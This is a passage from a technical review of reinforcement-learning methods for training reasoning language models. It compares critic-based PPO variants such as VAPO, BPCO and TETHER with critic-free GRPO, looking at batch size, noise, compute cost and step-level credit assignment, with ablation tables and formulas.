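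| Removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the critic | 11 | 49 |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33 | 27 |
| Length-adaptive λ | 45 | 15 |
| Larger increases in probability | 46 | 14 |
| Equal weight for all tokens | 53 | 7 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 | 6 |
| Groups of 16 responses per prompt | 55 | 5 |

The seven losses are not shares of VAPO's improvement, because they add up to 123 points and VAPO beat the original PPO run by only 55. So although the three largest losses all involve the critic, they don't show that it accounts for most of the improvement. The first two rows show that a badly trained critic ruins a run that depends on it. None of the seven tests replaced the critic with the group mean and kept everything else the same, which would be needed to show what a good critic adds.

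VAPO gained 6 points from extra imitation of correct responses, which DAPO did not use. If imitation had helped DAPO as much, only about 4 points of VAPO's 10-point lead would be left to attribute to the critic. This is a rough estimate of the critic's effect.

On the other hand, VAPO's list of changes does not include DAPO's handling of overlong responses or its replacement of uniform groups, which together added 17 points to DAPO. A critic reduces the need to replace uniform groups, because 16 right answers still produce an update if the critic predicted a success rate of 0.8. The critic may therefore have contributed more than 10 points or fewer than 4.

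### Five repairs to critic-based training

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) investigated why training with a critic is often unstable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a small set, so a failure points to a fault in the optimisation. They started with PPO at λ = 1 and changed one component at a time. They sampled 1,024 responses per iteration and used AIME 2025 to check for overfitting.

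PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. The first fix replaced PPO's clip on the probability ratio. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.001 only to 0.0012, while another's can rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The replacement, DPPO, limits the change in probability itself, so both probabilities can change by the same amount. With this change, training became stable at λ = 1. DPPO changes the policy update and also works without a critic.

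At λ = 0.99 training became unstable again, because errors in the critic's predictions now affected the policy's advantage estimates. Qi and colleagues kept this harder setting to test the next fixes.

Their second repair keeps the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. The usual critic outputs an unrestricted number $z$ and might predict 1.3 for a reward that cannot exceed 1. A correct answer could then get a negative advantage. For rewards of 0 and 1, the repaired critic converts $z$ as follows:

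$$V = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z)$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1. With this change, the training reward approached its maximum even at λ = 0.99.

The third fix, taken from VC-PPO, trains the critic only on the final reward. Before this change, the critic's explained variance rose close to 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The critic's targets contained its own earlier predictions, so it could match them without predicting the reward.

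The fourth repair stops normalising advantages across the batch. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. As the policy nears perfection, the true advantages shrink towards zero, and the updates should shrink too. Dividing by the standard deviation prevents this. If the standard deviation has fallen to 0.02, the division multiplies the remaining noise by 50. Subtracting the mean can also reverse an advantage's sign, since +0.10 becomes -0.05 in a batch that averages +0.15. Without normalisation, the model fitted the training problems about as well and overfitted less.

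Qi and colleagues' fifth repair was length-adaptive GAE with α = 0.4, under which about 8% of the reward's weight reaches the first token. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 later declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-adaptive version was the best compromise, which suggests that relying partly on the critic's predictions speeds up learning.

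### One response per prompt against sixteen

Qi and colleagues then compared the full recipe, BPCO, with Dr. GRPO and with an older critic recipe. The older recipe had separate λ settings, final-reward targets and length-adaptive GAE, and lacked only BPCO's limits on predictions and its removal of normalisation. All three methods used DPPO and the same total number of responses, but Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt and the critic methods sampled one.

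| Policy and task | BPCO against Dr. GRPO | BPCO against the older critic recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B model, about 40,300 mathematics problems, up to 24,000 tokens | Ahead | Ahead |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, mathematics, up to 12,000 tokens | Ahead | Far ahead |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, mathematics, up to 12,000 tokens | About equal | Far ahead |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended tasks graded against a rubric | Faster, about equal at the end | Slightly ahead |

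Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters with about 3 billion active at a time, stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps when trained with the older critic recipe. Two changes to the implementation reversed this result. A team that had tested only the older recipe could reasonably have concluded that critics fail at this scale, which is a good reason to distrust any comparison that uses a single, ordinary version of PPO.

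The comparison between BPCO and Dr. GRPO changes both the baseline (a critic or a group mean) and the number of responses per prompt. With one response per prompt, a batch of 1,024 responses covers 1,024 problems, while with groups of 16 it covers only 64. The wider range of problems could help BPCO even if its critic were no better than a group mean. But in VAPO's experiments, groups of 16 beat single responses by 5 points with the same total number of responses, so it is unclear which method the difference in grouping favours. A BPCO run with groups of 16 would help to separate the two effects.

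An advantage of using a critic is that the model can learn from one response per prompt. Wang and colleagues showed with SPPO that this does not require assigning credit to individual steps.

### Critics that can see the answer

Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy never receives. The proof that baselines don't bias the policy gradient still holds if the critic uses a reference answer, which the current token cannot influence, but not if it uses the grade of the response in progress.

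Like the labelled attempts in πPPO, a reference answer leaves the true values unchanged but makes them easier for the critic to predict. When Qi and colleagues showed the answer to BPCO's critic on the 40,300 problems, the policy learned faster and scored higher on AIME 2025. Official solutions also helped a little, although only 18% of the problems had one. On the set of 1,460 problems, showing the critic the answers led to earlier overfitting. On the rubric task, showing it the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy.

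Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral tested the idea on puzzles, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct and averaging two or three runs per method. They compared the group mean with a plain critic and with one that had extra information:

| Task | Responses per prompt | What the informed critic saw | Final training reward, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a mixture of generated puzzles | 8 | The correct answer | Informed critic, plain critic, group mean |
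| CodeIO, predicting a program's output or a possible input | 4 | The three other responses and their rewards | Informed critic, group mean, plain critic |
| Sudoku, filling one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid | Informed critic, group mean, plain critic |

The plain critic was only slightly worse than the group mean on CodeIO but clearly worse on Sudoku, where a response could run to 32,768 tokens. A critic judging a half-filled grid has to determine whether the grid can still be completed correctly, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle. Giving the critic the solved grid removes that difficulty, and Sudoku showed the largest gain from extra information.

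The CodeIO case applies more widely because the informed critic needed no reference answer. As in πPPO, the critic learned from other attempts at the same problem, which any method that samples groups of attempts already has.

All these runs used λ = 1 for both the critic and the policy, so the gains came from a better baseline. Consistent with this, the extra information raised explained variance least on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight and most on Sudoku, and the gains in reward followed the same order.

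The small groups made the group mean a noisier baseline. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, the average of three other rewards has a standard error of 0.29. That error adds a third to the variance of the advantages, compared with a fifteenth in a group of 16. A critic could therefore outperform the group mean by estimating each problem's difficulty more accurately, even if it learned nothing about the individual steps.

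Venkatraman and colleagues doubt that larger groups would favour the mean. They argue that going from 8 to 16 responses per group reduces its standard error only from 0.19 to 0.13 and halves the number of different problems in a batch. That argument is weaker for CodeIO and Sudoku, where the groups had only four responses.

### Mixing the critic with the group mean

A critic is least reliable at the start of training, when the group mean already works. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore also tested a mixture of the two, called TETHER, whose baseline is

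$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i^{\text{others}} + \rho\,V_{i,t}$$

Here $b_i^{\text{others}}$ is the average reward of the other responses in the group, and $V_{i,t}$ is the plain critic's prediction at token $t$. The weight ρ starts at 0. After each batch, the program finds the weight that would have minimized the squared error in predicting the batch's rewards, and moves ρ part of the way towards it. The new ρ applies only to later batches, which keeps the update unbiased.

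The mixture of the group mean and the critic's prediction can be more accurate than either alone if their errors differ. For example, when the group mean is too high for a response and the critic's prediction is too low, averaging them cancels some of the error.

This second experiment added MiniF2F, a set of mathematics problems that require computer-checked proofs. TETHER beat the plain critic on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku.

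The Sudoku result is odd because training with the critic alone did worst there, yet ρ rose highest on that task, so the critic was evidently contributing a lot to the predictions by the end. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's poor early predictions harmed the policy and that it never recovered. If so, training the critic for longer before the first policy update might have changed the ranking. They allowed only 20 critic updates before policy training began, to keep the number of responses similar across methods.

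### How these designs treat a mistake

The successful critic designs rely on their critics to very different degrees. To see what this means for step-level credit, suppose that response 4 from the algebra example ran to 8,000 tokens. The model notices the lost solution 2,400 tokens after it divides by x, and gives its answer another 2,400 tokens later. With a perfect critic, the division gets an advantage of

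$$-0.3 + 0.75\,\lambda^{2400} + 0.05\,\lambda^{4800}$$

The true advantage is −0.3. The other two terms are credit for the later recovery and the final answer.

| Setting | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Advantage of the division |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95, DeepSeek's weaker PPO run | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | −0.30 |
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.30 |
| BPCO, α = 0.4 | 0.08 | +0.07 |
| λ = 0.999888, a side test by Venkatraman and colleagues | 0.41 | +0.30 |
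| λ = 1, Open-Reasoner-Zero and the main runs of Venkatraman and colleagues | 1 | +0.50 |

Of the designs that worked well, only VAPO would penalise the division in this response. BPCO removes most of the false credit but does not penalise the division.

The side test used Reasoning Gym, with two runs per setting. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 significantly raised the reward for both the plain and the informed critic, even though mistakes like this one would still get positive credit. The gain is therefore more likely to come from lower noise than from assigning blame correctly.

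VAPO is the best evidence in this group that a critic's step-by-step predictions can guide long reasoning, because its early tokens had almost no other signal. But the table assumes a perfect critic, and nobody compared VAPO's predictions with the outcomes of fresh continuations. Other critics did poorly on that test, so VAPO's policy may have improved despite many wrong predictions about individual steps.

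### Equal responses, unequal costs

Comparisons that match the number of responses don't account for the extra resources a critic needs. In Venkatraman and colleagues' Reasoning Gym runs with groups of eight, GRPO, the group-mean method, used two machines with eight graphics processors each, while the critic methods used four such machines. On Sudoku, GRPO used four machines and the critic methods used six. GRPO could have used the extra machines to sample more responses per update, which also reduces noise. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison also omits the computation and memory needed to train the critic.

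Smaller critics need less memory and computation. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could guide a policy with 8 billion, though less well than a full-sized critic. Averaging two small critics hardly helped at first, because they made nearly the same predictions after starting from the same pretrained model and learning from the same data. The team then split the responses to each prompt between the two critics.

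The finished method beat PPO with a full-sized critic by more than 6% on Qwen3-4B-Base and by about 3% on the 8B and 14B models. It also beat GRPO. Peak memory was 20% lower than PPO's and each step took about 20 seconds less, so both were close to GRPO's. Better value estimates explain only part of the gain, because the method also ignores tokens on which the two critics agree closely. This alone added about 6 points in a test that reused each batch several times.

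The results may also depend on batch size. VAPO sampled 8,192 responses per round, while Venkatraman and colleagues used batches of 64 or 128. Wei and colleagues object that such comparisons typically use a single batch size and a narrow range of tasks. Larger batches reduce noise, as a better baseline does, so a critic that serves mainly as a baseline should help most in small batches. An advantage at 128 responses may therefore not carry over to 8,192.

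Finally, most of these teams proposed one of the methods they compared, so they had more reason to tune it than its rival. DeepSeek, which invented GRPO, reported PPO results for only two values of λ. Qi and colleagues compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO but not with DAPO, which had gained 8 points on AIME 2024 by replacing uniform groups.

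## An experiment that varies batch size, task length and reliance on the critic

Batch size could determine whether a critic helps or harms, because larger batches reduce noise but not the bias from relying on a critic's mistaken predictions.

Wei and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They varied the batch size, the length of the task and how heavily PPO relied on its critic, and compared each version of PPO with GRPO.

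### How a larger batch can change the winner

Popular optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore the length of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues looked only at its direction. They described each method with two numbers.

The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true policy gradient. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and larger batches do not change it. Dr. GRPO has an alignment of 1 because its average update is the true gradient multiplied by $(G-1)/G$.

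The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average update. Averaging over $B$ responses reduces it to $\nu/B$. If the average update has length 1, an update from a real batch has a length of about $\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, because the noise adds to its squared length. Its component along the true gradient is still $c$ on average. Dividing the component by the length gives the expected cosine between a batch's update and the true gradient:

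$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\;\approx\;\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

As an invented example, suppose GRPO has $c=1$ and ν = 4,000. A PPO that relies heavily on its critic has $c=0.8$ and ν = 1,000, and one that relies on it lightly has $c=0.98$ and ν = 2,500. Their expected cosines are:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
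| 4,096 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 65,536 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Heavy reliance on the critic gives the best direction in small batches, but its cosine can never exceed 0.8. GRPO overtakes it at the crossover batch size

$$B^*=\frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G-c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2-c_P^2}=\frac{0.64\times4000-1000}{1-0.64}\approx 4{,}300$$

where $P$ stands for PPO and $G$ for GRPO. Against the light version, the crossover comes at about 34,000. If a longer task doubled every noise scale, both crossovers would double too.

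At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so PPO's alignment is also 1. If PPO's noise is lower than GRPO's, GRPO can match PPO in very large batches but never outperform it. Alignment and noise scale separate two of the claims in this dispute. An alignment below 1 means the average update does not point exactly in the right direction, and a large noise scale means the method needs more samples.

### Three settings

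| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small two-layer network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Attempts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Policy updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training runs per configuration | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The two control tasks are standard simulations. In Pendulum, the policy applies a torque to swing a pole up and keep it upright. In HalfCheetah, it uses six controls to make a figure run. Both tasks normally give a reward after every action, but Wei and colleagues gave the total reward only at the end, to imitate an outcome reward.

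The mathematics runs used 10,000 problems with a reward of 1 or 0. The terminal agents typed commands on a sandboxed computer, and hidden tests of the computer's final state determined the reward.

Within each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy, used the same update rule and made the same number of updates from the same number of attempts. They differed in how they computed advantages and in how many attempts they made at each prompt. GRPO usually made 16, and PPO made one.

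PPO set its λ with length-adaptive GAE, where a larger α means less reliance on the critic. The last column below applies each setting to the 8,000-token version of response 4, assuming a perfect critic:

| α | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Advantage of dividing by x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | −0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | +0.13 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | +0.35 |

Only α = 0.1 would penalise the mistake. VAPO relied on its critic even more, with α = 0.05. BPCO used α = 0.4, which is close to the middle setting.

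### Where GRPO caught up

Wei and colleagues counted one method as ahead if its average score was higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead, or from which PPO no longer led:

| Task | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
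| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
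| Terminal agents | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

In the Pendulum runs with α = 0.1, the crossover rose from 4 to 256 to 65,536 attempts per update as the task grew from 5 to 25 to 200 actions. We can learn little about noise from the first value, because the five-action task is so easy that GRPO scored within 0.001 of its best score with four attempts per update.

GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relies heavily on the critic in six of seven comparisons, but it overtook the two versions that rely on it less in only 6 of 16, as Wei and colleagues note in their summary. The exception among the seven is odd because PPO with α = 0.1 lost its lead on the 200-action HalfCheetah task at a batch size of only 256, yet GRPO never pulled ahead, even at 65,536.

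The language models' average test scores were as follows:

| Task and batch size | GRPO (%) | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
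| Terminal agents, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the critic added two or three points with tiny batches and none with large ones. It helped the terminal agents more, adding up to 5.9 points at 512 attempts per update, but this gain also disappeared at 2,048.

These results are evidence against the idea that a critic helps mainly by finding the mistaken step. The setting that relies on the critic enough to penalise the division by x fell behind in large batches, while the versions of PPO that kept up with GRPO used the critic more like a baseline. In the control tasks, PPO at λ = 1 scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, so the light bootstrapping at α = 1.5 made almost no difference.

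In the smallest mathematics batches, α = 0.5 did about a point better than α = 1.5, so some bootstrapping may help when samples are scarce. Wei and colleagues did not run λ = 1 on the language models, so the size of that benefit is unclear.

### What the measured gradients explain

Wei and colleagues also checked the theory directly. They froze control policies at intervals during training and estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts. They then measured $c$ and ν for both methods at a batch size of 65,536 and used the formula to predict the cosines at smaller sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. The fit should be close, because the formula is almost exact when the length of the update varies little from batch to batch.

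In HalfCheetah, PPO's average update was less well aligned than GRPO's at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards, and the version with α = 0.1 became even less aligned as training continued. PPO had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic made the direction worse on average without reducing the noise.

GRPO's noise scale rose with the length of the task:

| Actions per attempt | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
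|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

This agrees with the argument that noise accumulates over a response, a process that *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares to a random walk. But the growth was uneven. Going from 5 to 25 actions multiplied the noise scale by 34 in Pendulum and 14 in HalfCheetah, while going from 25 to 200 multiplied it by only 1.2 and 2.1. Each point also comes from a single run per PPO setting. These results give no simple rule for extrapolating from 200 actions to 20,000 tokens.

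Even a crude baseline removes most of the noise, so a critic can only reduce the noise that remains. At the start of training on five-action Pendulum, the noise scale was about 70,000 with no baseline and 10 with the group mean.

The theory doesn't fully explain the results on the longest tasks. With a noise scale of 4,032, GRPO's expected cosine at a batch size of 65,536 is 0.97, so a perfect critic could improve the direction of an update by only about 3%. Yet both lighter versions of PPO scored higher than GRPO on 200-action HalfCheetah at that batch size. They also beat GRPO on 200-action Pendulum at a batch size of 16,384, where GRPO's cosine was about 0.98.

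One possible reason is that the measurements came from policies trained with smaller batches, and the noise may differ for policies trained with large ones. Small differences could also add up over 5,000 updates. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers single updates and that the two methods may follow different paths over a whole run.

### The cost of the critic

Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time each run needed. For terminal agents, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 attempts per update scored 33.8% using 91 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9%.

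The estimates leave out the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal agents. All the PPO runs shared that training, but even adding all of it to one run brings PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, less than half of GRPO's. The estimates also leave out the sandboxes' processor time, which would add more to runs with large batches.

At 2,048 attempts per update, the order reversed, and GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 responses per update had the highest average test score of any run and used less computation than every run with a larger batch.

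All runs within a setting made the same number of updates, so a GRPO run with a small batch took less time but did not get extra updates. Four times as many updates with 128 attempts each would take about as much compute as the GRPO run with 512. Nobody tested whether this longer run would have caught up with PPO, so the comparison does not show how to reach a given score with the least compute using either method.

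### Learning rates and the number of prompts

Because the number of updates was fixed, a run with 2,048 attempts per update trained on 16 times as much data as a run with 128. PPO and GRPO trained on equal amounts of data at each batch size, so the comparison between them is fair. But GRPO caught up with PPO at large batch sizes, where both methods had much more data as well as less noise.

Wei and colleagues also kept the learning rate the same for all batch sizes, which probably hurt results with the largest batches. In a Tencent study, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO and doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses. At an unchanged learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy. Multiplying the learning rate by √2 removed this increase. Tuning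 the learning rate might have raised both methods' scores with large batches, and it is hard to tell which would have gained more.

The Tencent study also provides some evidence about noise in longer reasoning, on problems selected with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. When an update is mostly noise, its length should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the number of responses per update. The measured length shrank almost exactly this way up to 8,192 responses. Doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 responses multiplied the length by 0.82, whereas pure noise would have multiplied it by 0.71. If the length is proportional to $\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where $\nu$ is the noise scale, this implies that $\nu$ is about 30,000.

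This estimate is rough because the two lengths come from separate training runs with different learning rates. But if it is close, most training runs on long reasoning use batches far smaller than the noise scale, so a critic could still help by reducing noise.

The number of attempts per prompt is another difference between the methods. At 128 attempts per update, GRPO's groups of 16 covered only eight tasks, while PPO covered 128. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, prove that with $m$ responses per prompt and an equally good baseline, the covariance of the update is

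$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\Sigma_w+m\,\Sigma_b\right)$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation among responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between prompts. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt can only add noise. In their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, eight responses per prompt consistently gave noisier updates than one, especially when the prompts came from several subjects. PPO's lead in small batches may therefore owe something to its wider range of prompts.

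The size of this effect depends on $\Sigma_b$. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found in *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* that variation among responses to the same prompt dominated the noise, so the total number of responses mattered much more than how they were grouped. Wei and colleagues' own check in mathematics fits this finding, since groups of 16 came within 0.02 of the best expected cosine at every batch size. They did not repeat the check on the terminal agents, where PPO had its largest lead.

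### How far the results apply to long reasoning

Neither the mathematics nor the terminal tasks tested one long, unbroken chain of reasoning. The mathematics responses were at most 4,096 tokens long, far shorter than what reasoning models write for hard competition problems. The terminal agents' attempts were much longer, but they were split into up to 64 turns, separated by command output.

The evidence that longer tasks delay the crossover therefore comes mainly from the control tasks. The results from the two language-model settings are consistent with a delay, but those settings differ in model, subject and training method as well as length. The batch sizes were also widely spaced, so each crossover can only be placed within a range. With α = 0.5, PPO lost its lead between batch sizes of 256 and 1,024 in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 on the terminal tasks. Those ranges overlap,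 so the true difference could be small. With α = 1.5, the ranges are 64 to 256 in mathematics and 512 to 2,048 on the terminal tasks, which is better evidence of a delay because they don't overlap.

It may also be better to measure the share of turns that affect the outcome, ρ, than to measure length. Pernot and Retault (2026) argue in *Drowning in Routine* that the harm from training without a critic depends on this share. A coding agent might make a few important decisions, such as which file to repair, among many routine ones. Under the paper's assumptions, a perfect critic that credits each turn separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt\rho$. Since the noise scale ν is the inverse square of that ratio, reducing ρ from 20% to 5% makes the ratio of GRPO's noise scale to PPO's four times as large.

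They confirmed this in a toy environment where they could set ρ exactly. The benefit shrinks as the critic's errors grow, and an agent that rarely faces routine choices gains little no matter how long its task is. Wei and colleagues did not measure ρ, so ρ could account for some of the difference between their tasks.

The terminal results come from one training run per configuration, and the standard errors measure only how much the scores varied over eight test passes of the same trained model. A lead of 5.9 points is large compared with the standard error of 0.8, but another training run could give a noticeably different lead.

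The critics also received information that a critic often lacks: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the hidden tests and target state on the terminal tasks. For mathematics, the team also trained a critic without this information, with α = 1.5. Its explained variance at the last token of the response was 0.53, compared with 0.97 for the informed critic, but the average test scores of the policies trained with the two critics differed by no more than 0.3 points. The result in mathematics evidently did not depend on the extra information, but the team did not run the same check on the terminal agents.

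In the control tasks, the critic's input included the reward accumulated so far, which nearly determines the final score late in an attempt. A model writing a proof has no such running total, so the control tasks may overstate how well a critic would do on long reasoning.

### Why an earlier study found critics essential

*Learning Without Critics?* (De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) reached a less qualified conclusion, that learned critics "remain essential for long-horizon tasks". The study compared PPO with GRPO and other critic-free baselines on five control tasks, with ten runs per configuration and a million simulation steps per run. PPO did much better on every task except CartPole, a short task of balancing a pole on a cart.

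Their GRPO learned from groups of eight attempts. Wei and colleagues also found PPO ahead on the longer control tasks at their smallest batch size, 16, so a difference in batch size could reconcile the two studies. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, provide some support for this. They compared PPO with a critic-free method whose baseline is the group's average return at each time step. After 200 rounds of training on HalfCheetah, the scores were:

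| Parallel simulations | Critic-free method | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 |

However, when de Oliveira and colleagues tried larger groups, groups of eight generally still did best. This is partly because larger groups meant fewer updates from the same number of steps, but the pattern largely persisted when they compared runs after equal numbers of updates. They suspect the cause is that each group mixed attempts from different starting positions, so the group mean reflected luck at the start as well as the quality of the policy. Wei and colleagues gave every attempt in a group the same starting state, just as GRPO gives them the same prompt.

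PPO also had an advantage that had little to do with noise. Because it could bootstrap, it updated the policy after every 128 steps in each simulation, while GRPO updated it only after complete episodes. An episode of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps by default, so a million steps gave PPO about 980 batches and GRPO 125. PPO could also use the reward from each step, whereas GRPO combined all the rewards in an episode into one score and credited every action with it.

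Reasoning models trained on final answers have no intermediate rewards for GRPO to discard. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that critic-free methods are better suited to language models than to control tasks, because a language model starts with a strong pretrained policy and its responses have a clear end.

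## Experiments that add step-level credit without a learned critic

If uniform credit holds back training on long responses, step-level credit should help even in methods that train no critic. Six methods from 2025 and 2026 test this. All keep the final-answer reward but distribute it differently across a response's tokens.

A gain over GRPO is hard to attribute to better credit assignment. Giving every step the same credit already produces the right update on average, so unbiased step-level credit can only reduce noise, and a better baseline or a larger batch can do that without distinguishing between steps. Several of the methods also change the size of the update, its average direction or the policy's entropy (the variety of its outputs), and any of these changes could raise scores without better credit.

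### Branching from the middle of a response

VinePPO samples fresh continuations after every reasoning step, which costs too much on long responses. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, cut each response into fewer pieces. Their version for short responses, SPO-chain, works like this:

- It marks every token that had a probability below 0.9 when the policy picked it. At these points the response could easily have gone another way.
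- It ends a segment after every five marked tokens.
- It samples nine continuations from each boundary and credits each segment with the change in their success rate.
- It applies this credit to the marked tokens only and leaves the other tokens out of the update.

With RhoMath 1.1B, SPO-chain scored 56.7% on GSM8K, against 45.7% for GRPO. It also stayed well ahead when both had trained for the same time. But the last step in the list needs no continuations, so the team could add it to GRPO on its own:

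| GSM8K accuracy (%) | All tokens | Marked tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

GRPO gained 7.9 of the 11 points when it ignored tokens the model was confident about, even though it still gave every remaining token the same credit. Estimating step values by sampling added 9.3 points over GRPO when both methods trained on all tokens, but only 3.1 when both trained on just the less confident tokens.

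Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask either directs credit to the tokens that matter or reduces overfitting. The overfitting explanation fits their finding that GRPO's responses became less varied during training while its validation accuracy stalled. Once a token's probability passes 0.9, the masked update stops reinforcing it in right answers, which should preserve variety. Because the mask depends on which token the policy picked, it also breaks the condition in the proof about baselines and changes the average update.

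The team also varied the segment size. Segments with two marked tokens worked slightly better than segments with five, and segments with a hundred worked much worse. On these short solutions, assigning credit to each token would add little over assigning it to short segments.

SPO-tree, built for longer reasoning, reuses its continuations as training data. The policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, for a total of 216 responses. A branch's value is the average reward of the responses that continue from it, and its credit is that value minus the average for its siblings.

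Suppose a smaller tree has two openings, each with two endings. Opening A leads to rewards of 1 and 1, and opening B to 1 and 0. Their values are 1 and 0.5, so A gets +0.25 and B gets −0.25, while B's two endings get +0.5 and −0.5. The correct response that begins with B therefore gets negative credit for its opening and positive credit for its ending, as a good teacher would mark response 4 in the algebra example.

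The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and tested it on 500 competition problems under three length limits:

| Token limit in the test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | SPO-tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8, which is within sampling error for 500 problems. On AIME 2024 the two methods tied at the two longer limits. With enough tokens to finish, both models solved about the same number of problems, so SPO-tree mainly trained its model to reach answers in fewer tokens. That is useful, but it is poor evidence that uniform credit stops a model from learning harder reasoning. SPO-tree also used the mask and GRPO did not, so even the shorter solutions may not come from the branching.

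The tree divides only the first 1,200 tokens of a response. All later tokens share one credit value, and in a 10,000-token response they would make up 88% of the text.

### Choosing where to branch

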